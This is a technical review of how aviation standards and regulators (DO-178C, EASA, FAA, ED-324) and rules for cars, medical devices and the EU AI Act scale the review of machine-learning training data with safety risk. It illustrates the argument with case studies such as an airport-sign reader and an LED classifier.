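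Written requirements about the data cause a different problem. Testers normally verify a high-level requirement by running the program, but running the sign reader cannot show whether its training data contained 200 snow-covered signs. Someone has to count them in the dataset. DO-178C does not assign that job to anyone, so the developers' own plan must assign it.

### Does the exemption follow from the risk?

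A critic could object that Dmitriev and colleagues exempt the training data from the software objectives simply by defining training as outside the software project.

For handwritten software at level D, DO-178C has no objective that requires a review of the low-level requirements or the source code, because a failure would be minor. The network is therefore treated no more leniently than handwritten software, which answers part of the objection.

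But that answer explains only why nobody has to review the network, not why the training data is exempt. To find out whether low risk is the reason, we can change the placement and the risk one at a time.

- If the sign reader stays at level D but its images count as high-level requirements, reviewers have to check them for compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability. The network, the images and the consequences of a failure are all the same as before.
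- If the placement stays the same but the risk rises, the development data remains exempt. Suppose an airline starts to fly with a single pilot who relies on the warning, and the safety assessors raise the software to level C. Objectives for the network now apply, but there are still none for the images that trained it.

An exemption based on low risk would end when the risk rose, so the critic is right about the development data. The problem is mostly theoretical for now, because developers who used this placement at level C could not meet the objectives for traceability and coverage and so would not get approval. If researchers found a way to meet those objectives for the network alone, a developer could reach level C without anyone reviewing the training data.

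Training that is moved to the system level is still subject to ARP4754A, the standard for aircraft systems, which sets objectives for requirements, validation, verification and configuration management. Dmitriev and colleagues describe these as "black-box" objectives because they do not depend on the technology inside a component. An engineer can meet them by showing that the sign reader meets the system's requirements, without reviewing the training data.

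### EASA sets objectives for the data itself

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) largely avoids the question of placement. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, contains objectives that apply directly to data. It adds a stage called learning assurance between designing the system and writing the software. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification going up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

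The main data objectives are shown here in simplified form, with the sign reader as an illustration.

| Objective | The developer should... | For the sign reader, for example |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | write quality requirements for all the data | State how tightly a box must fit a sign |
| DM-01 | identify sources and collect data that fits the operational design domain | Film at airports in every permitted kind of weather |
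| DM-02 | ensure that the labels meet the quality requirements | Check boxes drawn by an outside company |
| DM-03 to DM-05 | define and document how the data changes before training | Record how a program crops and rescales the images |
| DM-06 | divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets | Assign whole airports to one set |
| DM-07 | verify the data against its requirements throughout | Count the images of snow at night |
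| DM-08 | confirm that the operational design domain and the datasets are appropriate | Ask whether the domain should include unlit signs |

Reviews under DM-07 and DM-08 can catch different faults. A reviewer working on DM-07 compares the data with written requirements and will miss a condition that nobody wrote down. DM-08 also covers the domain itself, so the reviewer has a reason to question the list of conditions. EASA separately expects experts in the aircraft system and in the network to review the domain's parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other.

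To assess completeness under DM-07, EASA suggests counting the examples in every combination of conditions, with numerical ranges divided into intervals. It also suggests principal component analysis, which reduces each example to two or three numbers that an engineer can plot. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly, so an empty area may indicate missing data. But the reduction can put two very different conditions at the same point. A representative dataset may also fill the plot unevenly, because some conditions are more common than others. MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning for aviation, found that assessing completeness takes several methods and much expert judgement in each case.

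One of EASA's hardest objectives, LM-04, is to provide a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on unfamiliar data. EASA calls the assessment of the data's completeness and representativeness a prerequisite for such a bound. For example, a bound calculated from summer images does not guarantee how the network will perform in snow.

A developer who cannot fully meet the learning assurance objectives may be able to compensate by adding protection elsewhere in the system. EASA's example is a monitor that detects bad outputs and switches to a conventional backup. EASA thinks developers are more likely to need such protection when the function is more critical. It does not allow the protection to make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

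### How EASA's objectives scale with level

For each objective and assurance level, EASA assigns one of three grades: the developer should satisfy the objective with independence, should satisfy it, or may decide whether to satisfy it. A requirement can also be stricter at some levels than at others. EASA expects strict independence between datasets where failures would be serious, but for less critical uses it may let a limited share of test images also appear in the development data.

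A simple calculation shows how much difference such an overlap could make. If a share r of the test images also appears in the training set, and the network gets all of those right, then

measured error rate = (1 − r) × error rate on new images

With an overlap of 10%, a network that misses 5% of new signs would appear to miss 4.5%. An engineer who has a measurement of the overlap can correct for the difference, or tolerate it if the failure would be minor. Undetected near-copies would make the correction too small.

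The "Level 1 & 2" in the concept paper's title refers to EASA's AI levels, which describe how much authority people give a system, from assistance at Level 1 to advanced automation at Level 3. These levels are largely independent of assurance levels. A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot could still be safety-critical, and EASA would then grade its data objectives by the higher assurance level.

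EASA will initially accept no learned components at assurance levels A or B. Its reasons are that there is little operational experience and that nobody yet has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It will initially accept networks trained on unlabelled data only at level D.

In ordinary systems, designers can sometimes give a component a lower level because an independent component would catch its failure. EASA rules out such reductions for the parts that make up a learned component, so designers cannot use the architecture to bring them within this limit. GE's three-channel runway system, which its engineers studied at level A, would therefore be outside the limit even if they added more channels. The helicopter's obstacle warning, at level C, is just inside it.

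In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It also says that a network's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Similarly, it says that an AI tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but that otherwise the depth of qualification should match the risk. On that basis, a developer who used another model to label the airport signs could have people check every label or qualify the labelling model.

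### European rules are still at the proposal stage

The concept paper is not law, but EASA applies the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. A developer who relied only on the 2022 analysis could therefore meet every DO-178C objective at level D and still face questions from EASA about the data.

EASA is preparing permanent rules under a project called RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link it to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the project in a phase of work running from 2024 to 2027.

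The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant to support the areas of aviation named in the AI Act and possibly others later. The specifications are generic, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build them into the regulations for each area. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work, but not the second.

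In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and advanced automation. According to a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it would also let developers lower the assurance level by one step if they show that a system makes flying safer overall. The draft would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, and a dedicated EASA board would decide each case.

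Such a rule would make the review of the data depend less on the consequences of a failure. Suppose the helicopter's obstacle warning moved from level C to level D because it prevented far more collisions than it caused. A missed wire would be as dangerous as before, but the developers might have to provide less evidence about their images.

### The FAA decides project by project

The FAA published its own roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European regulator's approach "standards-first" and the FAA's "applications-first". The FAA expects applicants to use existing processes unless these are clearly inadequate. If a project needs something new, the applicant and the FAA agree on it in an issue paper, which records how that project will show compliance.

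According to the roadmap, approvals should start with narrow functions of low criticality, such as advice to pilots at level D, and move to more critical ones as confidence grows. The FAA also sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as ways to gain experience. Its first approvals will cover only "learned" AI, whose weights are frozen before use, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

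The roadmap contains no detailed certification rules, so it does not set the level at which a data review becomes necessary. Starting at level D limits the harm from a mistake, but it does not exempt the data. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics, including data completeness. Collins Aerospace, the first applicant to agree on an issue paper, described its training data even though its function was at level D.

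Unlike a fixed table, this approach lets an engineer and a regulator ask for the evidence that matters for a particular function. If the network has a few numerical inputs, they might agree on dense test data. If it uses camera images, they might want to know which airports the images came from. But the next applicant cannot be sure that the same evidence will be enough, so Bezzecchi and colleagues want both regulators to publish more of their expectations for common uses.

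### The industry standard is not finished

A shared standard could reduce these differences, as DO-178C did for ordinary software. EUROCAE and SAE International have been developing one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019, and they presented its seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. The first edition is to cover only supervised learning that takes place before use, and only up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment assigns a higher level. The committee describes the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

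For aircraft, this matches EASA's initial limit of levels C and D. The draft standard and EASA differ on ground equipment, such as air traffic control systems, which uses a separate scale called software assurance levels. The draft extends to level 2 on that scale, which EASA's concept paper puts in the same column as aircraft level C, but EASA initially excludes level 2. A developer of a level 2 system could therefore follow the standard completely and EASA would still not accept the system at first.

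The draft standard requires developers to verify their datasets, regardless of how an engineer would classify the data under DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a data management process that covers quality criteria, collection, preparation and splitting into training, validation and test sets. A separate verification process then confirms that the datasets and the trained network meet their requirements. The objectives and required evidence are to vary with the effect of a failure on safety, so developers will probably have to show less at level D than at level C.

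The size of the reduction will not be certain until the final text appears. The draft received about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot that ended in April 2025, and the committee warned that the number of objectives could still change. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited further comments until mid-September. The committee planned another ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

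ED-324 missed its June date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the group's next meeting for 7 December 2026, still shows the standard as a draft, now targeted for 31 December. The companion report of worked use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. Developers may therefore have the standard for months before they have official examples of how to apply it, including how much data evidence is enough at each assurance level.

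The delay also matters for the European rules, because EASA was already worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support RMT.0742. Once the standard is finished, both regulators would still have to accept it as a means of compliance. Until they do, a company that wants to sell the sign reader in both Europe and the United States has to satisfy EASA's data objectives and negotiate separately with the FAA over its evidence.

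## What happened when developers put data forward as evidence?

No finished standard specifies how much evidence developers need about their data, but several teams have built networks for aircraft and tried to provide enough. Dmitriev and colleagues built the airport-sign reader twice, first for level D and then for level C, and their two studies show most clearly what the data contributed.

### The sign reader at level D

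Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that reads airport signs aloud to a taxiing pilot. The pilot still looks for signs and steers, so a failure would be minor. A neural network finds each sign in a camera image, draws a box around it, and decides whether it is a red instruction sign or a yellow information sign. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words. The system has to recognise signs less than 75 metres away in normal light and clear visibility, and the network has to find more than 95% of them. The researchers chose these figures arbitrarily.

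They found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they made their own with FlightGear, a flight simulator.

1. A script looks up the positions of an airport's signs in the simulator's database.
2. For each sign, it chooses viewpoints along an assumed taxi route, varying the distance, heading and sideways offset.
3. The simulator draws the view from each point.
4. The program calculates where the sign appears and stores the image with its box and label.

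The process produced about 30 labelled images a minute on an ordinary PC. The researchers generated about 1,000 images of four US airports in various weather and at various times of day, and kept 500. They shuffled these and put 275 in the training set, 75 in the validation set and 150 in the test set. Because a random shuffle can put views of the same sign in both the training and test sets, the test images may have been easier than images from an unfamiliar airport.

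The network scored above 99% on the validation images but did worse on the test images. The researchers examined the failures and found two faults in the data. Some conditions had too few training images, and errors in the simulator setup had put some boxes in the wrong place. They made corrections, enlarged the dataset in stages from 100 images to 500, and repeated the tests until the network met its requirement. By then the test set had influenced the training, so the final score on it was not a fair estimate of the network's performance.

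For a more realistic test, the researchers took about 50 frames from YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft and labelled them by hand. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the real and synthetic test images combined, but they did not report a separate figure for the real images. Even a perfect result on 50 independent images would support only a miss rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The requirement is a miss rate below 5%, which would take 59 such images without a miss to support. The researchers wanted to demonstrate the method rather than test exhaustively. They later used the real images for further training, so those images can no longer serve as a test.

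They measure success by what they call "average precision", but they calculate it as the share of the signs present that the network finds. Most engineers call that recall, and it does not count false alarms. A separate set of abnormal images tests for false alarms, for example with objects that carry text but are not signs. However, if an abnormal image shows a real sign in poor visibility, the network passes whether it detects the sign correctly or reports nothing. A network that never reported a sign would therefore pass every abnormal test, though it would fail the normal ones.

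In this study, the written requirements and the training images together serve as the high-level requirements. The team therefore reviewed the training images for accuracy, consistency and compliance. The 2022 level D analysis did not require this review because it kept training outside the software project. The team also sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they test, and reviewers confirmed that every requirement had test images. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet all the necessary DO-178C objectives at level D. They ran the network on a PC rather than an aircraft's computer, and no regulator assessed their evidence.

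### Tagged images at level C

The level C version warns the crew, or brakes automatically, when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. Dmitriev and colleagues kept the functional requirements from level D and added written requirements for the datasets.

| Condition | The datasets shall contain images for each of these values |
|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
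| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
| Distance to the sign | 10–12, 12–14 and 14–16 metres |
| Height of the camera | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6 and 1.6–1.9 metres |
| Sideways offset | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4 and 1.4–2 metres |

The requirements don't specify quantities, so a single image of snow would be enough. They don't mention combinations either. The table allows 1,296 full combinations, but the published records cover 552 images, so at least 744 combinations have no image in that set.

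The team tagged each image while preparing the data. A tool they wrote, DataTrace, fetches the written requirements from a database and links each one, in both directions, to the images with the matching tag. It also produces a matrix that lists the images for each requirement and a histogram of the number of images per requirement. The team used the matrix to check a sample of images against the requirements. They do not report how large the sample was or how many mistakes they would have accepted, so nobody can work out what the check implies about the remaining images.

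The matrix gives these counts for weather and time of day:

| Weather | Images | Time of day | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 228 | Dawn | 180 |
| Rain | 108 | Morning | 156 |
| Fog | 96 | Dusk | 144 |
| Snow | 48 | Afternoon | 72 |
| **Total** | **480** | **Total** | **552** |

The weather column adds up to 72 fewer than the 552 images. Those 72 images either have no weather tag or have one that the requirements don't include. Anyone can find this gap by adding up the column, which is a good reason to produce such a matrix. Distance and camera height each have a single tag, attached to every image, so the matrix doesn't show whether the images cover all three ranges.

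A more serious problem is that the data requirements do not match the system's requirements. The system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but the data requirements stop at 16 metres. At 20 knots, an aircraft covers 16 metres in about 1.6 seconds, and the system may take half a second of that to detect the sign. The system requirement also specifies clear visibility, while the data requirements include fog and snow. A dataset could therefore satisfy every data requirement and still be unsuitable for the system. A reviewer could find the mismatch by comparing the two lists, but DataTrace would not reveal it, because it only links images to the data requirements.

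### How much does the second network carry?

For level C, the researchers also added a second network that differs from the original in its design, programming language and developer. They trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane, and stored the two datasets separately. A monitor compares the two networks' answers. It marks the output as invalid if they disagree about the type of sign or if their boxes, A and B, overlap too little. The measure of overlap is

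overlap = area shared by A and B ÷ total area covered by A and B

On test images from FlightGear, the overlap averaged 0.66. (The paper gives its standard deviation as 0.54, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1. The researchers' fitted curve implies about 0.15.) The researchers set the minimum overlap at 0.32 to keep the system available, with a valid output more than 95% of the time. At that limit, two boxes of equal size can be half a box-width apart and still count as agreeing. The researchers did not report how many wrong answers meet the limit.

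The second network scored 100% on its test set, but the paper doesn't give the size of that set or the number of signs the combined system missed. As with the runway system's three channels, the protection depends on the networks failing on different images. Using two simulators helps if one draws signs unrealistically. But both datasets follow the same written requirements, so neither has to contain a sign 40 metres away or a sign at night.

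The study lists 23 objectives that level C adds to those for level D. They can be grouped by the evidence that supports them.

| Evidence | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Review of the written requirements, including those for data | 3 |
| The trained networks as a design, and reviews of that design | 3 |
| Tests of the networks | 5 |
| Checks of the test cases, procedures and results | 3 |
| Tests of the networks in place of tests of the final code | 4 |
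| The second network and the monitor | 4 |
| Ordinary analysis of how the program's parts interact, not carried out | 1 |

The paper's summary credits the redundant design with five objectives, but its detailed table supports only four: identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing the network to the high-level requirements, covering the low-level requirements with tests, and achieving statement coverage. A neural network cannot meet these four by itself, and reviewing the data does not help with any of them. Only one of the 23 objectives depends directly on checking a dataset, the test data. Reviewing the training images supports objectives that already apply at level D.

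The step from D to C therefore depends mainly on the second network. Separate datasets support that step by making it more plausible that the networks will fail independently.

The redundancy argument lets each network meet level D instead of level C, but a regulator might not accept it. EASA rules out such reductions for learned components, so each network would have to meet level C by itself. EASA's guidance also has no equivalent of the four objectives that the second network was meant to cover, so the developers would instead have to meet EASA's data and learning objectives in full.

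### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace took the evidence for its Recommended Cruise Level function to the FAA and worked with the regulator on the function for more than a year. The function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computation. It is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins explains that the function was not a new capability and that the aim was to test the route to certification.

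Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the white paper that the company submitted. It covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the datasets, how the company collected and curated them, and how it trained the network, including the tools and settings
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's criteria.

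The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show that the network meets the airworthiness rules. An approved issue paper records the agreement, which applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders (minimum standards for particular types of equipment). The FAA relaxed no requirements on the grounds that the network was only a small part of the software. The published account contains no dataset sizes, error rates or pass marks, so other developers cannot learn from it how much evidence about data was enough. The FAA considered the design, the data and the test results together, and the account does not indicate how much weight the data had.

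The issue paper does not approve the finished equipment, and neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the function has entered service. AIN's *Collins Maps Automation Push for Flight Deck, ATC* (2026), a July overview of the company's plans, does not mention the function, though a short overview could easily leave out something already in use.

A network that imitates an existing algorithm is much easier to test than one that reads images, because the algorithm supplies the right answer. Engineers can subtract the algorithm's output from the network's to find the error for as many inputs as they want, without labelling any data. Rare conditions are as easy to test as common ones. For example, if a network had four input variables, such as weight, temperature, wind and remaining distance, testing 50 values of each would require 6.25 million combinations. If the algorithm took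 one second for each, 100 computers would finish in about 17 hours.

Engineers can sometimes cover the gaps between the tested values as well. Let e be the largest error they found, and let K_N and K_f be the most that the network's and the algorithm's outputs can change per unit of distance between inputs. For any input within a distance d of a tested one,

|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ e + (K_N + K_f) · d

The bound does not work where the algorithm's output jumps, for instance from one permitted altitude to the next. Engineers could avoid this by having the network predict a quantity that changes smoothly, such as fuel use, and calculating the altitude from that. The network will reproduce any mistakes in the algorithm, but people can review the algorithm as ordinary software.

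The sign reader has no such algorithm to imitate. If an algorithm could find every sign and ran fast enough, the developers could use it instead of a neural network. The FAA's agreement with Collins is therefore a weak guide to the evidence the agency would want for a network that processes camera images.

### A perfect score on the wrong question

Some developers write a safety argument instead of working through a list of objectives. Researchers in Sweden used AMLAS to build and publish a complete argument for SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system that recognises pedestrians. They collected the data in a simulator, so their argument is about simulated roads. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, used physical measurements and reported in detail where the data fell short.

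The ADIMA system identifies what someone has plugged into an aircraft's shared computer by measuring how the voltage changes with the current. In the trial, it had to recognise four colours of LED. The cabin lighting version is at level D. The emergency lighting version is at level A, partly because treating another device as an LED could start a fire.

The researchers took 20 LEDs of each colour and measured each one 20 times, which gave 1,600 curves from only 80 LEDs. They picked the training and validation curves at random from these, so most validation curves would have come from an LED that also supplied training curves.

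The classifier was right on every training and validation curve. When the researchers connected motors or left ports empty, it still named an LED colour every time, mostly with 100% confidence. This could happen even if all 1,600 curves were correct, so checking their labels would not have revealed the problem. The researchers tried adding a "garbage" class for everything that was not a known LED, but this did not reliably solve it.

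A second network, an autoencoder that compresses each curve and then reconstructs it, worked better. It reconstructs a curve accurately only when the curve resembles the training data. The average squared error was about 0.00006 for an intact LED, 0.1 for an unknown device and 10 for an empty port, so the system could reject motors and empty ports before the classifier received them.

The autoencoder was less reliable at judging an LED's age. It marked 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged LEDs as new. The written requirement for judging an LED's health allowed about 5% false positives and under 1% false negatives. The researchers accepted the results because an aged LED still lights up. That may be sensible, but if so, the requirement should say that an aged LED counts as healthy.

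A test at different temperatures accidentally exposed another gap. It included a different type of green LED, which the autoencoder did not reject because its curve resembled that of a normal blue LED. The training data contained many LEDs of each colour, but they were all of the same type and make. A data requirement for several makes would have exposed the gap before training.

Luettig and colleagues compared their work with EASA's objectives, several of which it does not cover. These include DM-08, on whether the datasets and the operational design domain are appropriate, and LM-04, which requires a generalisation bound. They consider neither applicable at level D. For level A, they built an argument from the Overarching Properties and marked the claims they could not support, including that the operational design domain is complete and representative and that the test data is sufficient.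 They acknowledge that their case for emergency lighting is unfinished.

### Giving the evidence a score

Reviewing data by hand is slow, and developers may have to repeat it whenever the data or the conditions of use change. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose automating part of this review. Software checks the dataset for missing items, unusual images and changes in distribution, and people review what it cannot judge. The results become scores out of 100, and a weighted average of these scores gives an overall level of confidence.

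The researchers tried this on Air Sight, a system for surveillance aircraft that recognises military and civilian vehicles. They placed it at level D.

| Process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 30% |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 20% |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% |
| **Overall** | **74.7** | |

On their scale, 74.7 is "moderate assurance", and they conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for level D, though no regulator reached that conclusion. DO-178C does not use an average score, so a strong result in verification cannot make up for a missing objective in quality assurance. On the same scale, Air Sight's quality assurance alone would rate as "insufficient".

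Two of the averaged scores concern the data. Dataset quality scored 80 and makes up 40% of the development score, and dataset certification scored 84.8 and makes up 20% of the verification score. Together they make up 19% of the total. If dataset quality had scored zero, the overall result would have been about 65, which still counts as "limited assurance". Dataset quality scored lower than certification partly because some records did not specify the lighting or weather. Without that information, a reviewer cannot count how many images show fog, so a score of 80 seems generous.

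To test their approach, Sridhar and colleagues added random noise to the validation images. The network then found 75% of the vehicles, and 79% of its detections were correct. They describe the loss of performance as minimal but do not give the figures for clean images. The network's predictions shifted by less than 30%, their threshold for recertifying the system, but they do not explain why that threshold is right for a level D system.

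Automatic checks like these are useful for repetitive work, such as comparing this month's images with last month's. The single score is harder to defend, because it hides which evidence is missing.

### Has a regulator accepted a data review at level C?

Of these cases, only the Collins function has a published agreement with a regulator. The function is at level D, and the evidence included test results as well as a description of the data. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues also mentioned several applications to EASA and expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year, but they did not name the functions or their assurance levels.

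At level C and above, the published cases are all research. The FAA published the level A runway study by Paul and colleagues, but the system in it is hypothetical, and the FAA does not approve a design by publishing a report on it. None of these cases shows a regulator accepting a data review as sufficient, and none of the researchers proposed that one should. They all added protection outside the main network: a second network for the sign reader, an autoencoder for the LEDs, and three channels for the runway system.

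The cases also suggest how developers find faults in data. Running a network on new inputs revealed the sign reader's misplaced boxes, the classifier's confident answers about motors and the unfamiliar green LED. The clearest fault that a reader could find without running a network was the gap between 16 and 75 metres, and finding it requires comparing two sets of written requirements rather than inspecting images.

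## How do rules outside aviation tie data review to risk?

Developers also put learned components into cars, medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Each field has its own rules or guidance on data, which differ in what a developer must show, who examines it, and whether the developer needs more evidence when a failure could do more harm.

| | What developers show about the data | Who examines it | Does the demand rise with risk? |
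|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 | The datasets meet safety requirements written for that vehicle | Safety assessors and, in some countries, an approval authority | Yes, but each project works out by how much |
| Medical devices: US draft guidance | Where the training and test data came from, how people labelled it, and how well it represents the patients | The regulator, before sale | Partly, through the approval route |
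| High-risk AI: Article 10 of the EU AI Act | The data is relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible | The developer or an outside body, depending on the system | No, once a system counts as high-risk |

### Cars

Car makers grade dangerous faults with ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Engineers score each fault for severity (1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters (exposure, 1 to 4), and for how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (1 to 3). The total determines the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL.

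| Total score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL | D | C | B | A | None |

ASIL letters run in the opposite order from aviation's levels, so D is the strictest. An emergency brake that stops the car for no reason on a motorway might score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL D. If the brake works only in car parks, the severity might fall to 1 and the level to B. As in aviation, a stricter level requires stricter evidence. For example, ISO 26262 strongly recommends modified condition/decision coverage only at ASIL D.

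These levels apply to malfunctions, and a gap in the training data does not cause one in the usual sense. A pedestrian detector malfunctions if a memory fault corrupts its weights, but if it misses someone in the dark because its developers had no night images, every part is working as built. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations. It has no integrity levels. Instead, developers decide how much risk may remain and collect evidence that the actual risk is below that limit.

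ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It leaves hazard analysis to them, so the ASIL is set outside ISO/PAS 8800, much as an aircraft's safety assessment sets the software level. Its introduction explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Developers must therefore argue for each project that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the engineering consultancy LHP, an ASIL B function directly constrains what the training data must contain, such as coverage of the operational design domain. But a developer cannot look up, for example, how many more night images ASIL D needs than ASIL B.

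The specification lists properties to consider. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives nine. The questions here are illustrations, not official definitions.

| Property | A reviewer of a pedestrian detector's data might ask |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does each box fit closely around the pedestrian? |
| Correctness | Is the object in the box really a pedestrian? |
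| Completeness | Are there night images, if the car will drive at night? |
| Representativeness | Are children as common in the images as on real streets? |
| Independence | Do the test images come from different streets? |
| Integrity | Could someone have altered the files unnoticed? |
| Temporality | Are the images recent enough to include electric scooters? |
| Traceability | Which requirement is each group of images there to meet? |
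| Verifiability | Can anyone check the answers to these questions? |

Completeness here means that no data or metadata is missing and that the dataset covers the conditions of use. ETSI's metrics treat these as two properties.

Developers derive dataset requirements from the component's safety requirements, then design, build, verify and validate the dataset. Throughout, they analyse how shortcomings in the data could lead to harm and write a new requirement for each gap they find. They also maintain the dataset after the car goes on sale, because streets change. Abbaspour and colleagues regard existing standards as high-level guidance and propose turning the properties into measurable targets for each project.

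The specification is not law, and a manufacturer that follows it presents the argument mainly to safety assessors. ISO 26262 requires these assessors to be more independent at higher ASILs. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before it is sold, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have also published a report on AI and functional safety for all industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It classifies systems by the AI's task and by how well existing safety standards suit the technology. For the class of technology that existing standards suit best, ISO 26262 may be enough by itself. Neither scale is an integrity level, so an engineer cannot use them to determine how much data evidence an ASIL D component needs. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts much of the report's general framework but not its classes.

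### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its most detailed advice on training data in a 67-page draft in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The guidance was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). An FDA guidance agenda places the final version on its B-list, for topics the agency will work on as resources permit. Even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations, and a manufacturer may meet the law in another way.

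The draft asks the manufacturer to describe both the training data and the test data when it applies to sell the device. For a network that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays, that would include:

- which hospitals and scanners the images came from, and how the manufacturer selected and processed them
- how doctors decided on the right answer for each image, and how certain that answer is
- how the manufacturer kept the test data independent of the training data, for example by using other hospitals
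- how well the patients in the data represent those on whom doctors will use the device.

The FDA also wants performance figures for groups of patients. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, describes an expectation that developers will test across representative populations and address bias early. However, separate results by age and sex would not have exposed the network that did worst on untreated patients, because that required a record of which patients already had a chest drain.

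The same questions about data apply to every medical device with an AI function, but the approval route depends on risk. For a low- or moderate-risk device, the manufacturer can usually use the 510(k) route, which involves showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. About 96% of AI devices have taken this route, often with limited clinical evidence. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which typically requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Fewer than 1% of AI devices have gone through it. Under the FDA's general software guidance, the manufacturer also has to submit more of its design and test records if a fault could probably lead to death or serious injury.

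The FDA can also review plans for data that nobody has collected yet. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance that lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. If the plan includes retraining, it must explain how the manufacturer will collect the new data, retrain the network and test the result. The reviewer then judges a procedure for choosing images instead of the images themselves, so the plan's limits matter a great deal. For example, a plan that allows "additional X-rays" would let in far more data than one that allows X-rays from three named types of scanner.

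### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Europe's AI Act covers many kinds of system, but its data duties apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Others serve sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and the control of gas supplies. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current wording of the data duties. Software that ranks job applicants can illustrate the main ones.

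| The provider must... | For the ranking software, that could mean asking |
|---|---|
| record the data's origin and, for personal data, why someone first collected it | Did these applicants send their CVs to a different employer? |
| document how it labelled, cleaned and combined the data | Who removed the incomplete CVs, and by what rule? |
| state its assumptions about what the data measures | Does the label "hired" reflect ability or a manager's taste? |
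| assess whether it has enough suitable data | Are there enough applicants for each type of job? |
| look for biases that could harm health, safety or rights, and reduce them | Does the software rank equally qualified women lower? |
| identify gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | Are there almost no applicants over 60? |
| take account of the place and setting of use | Will a model trained on German CVs work in Portugal? |

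Training, validation and test data must also be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. A summary on the same page omits that qualification and describes the data simply as "free of errors", a standard almost no large dataset could meet. Under the legal text, a provider with 0.5% wrong labels has not automatically broken the law, but should be able to explain why it could not reasonably do better. If developers built the system without training a model, the duties apply only to the test data.

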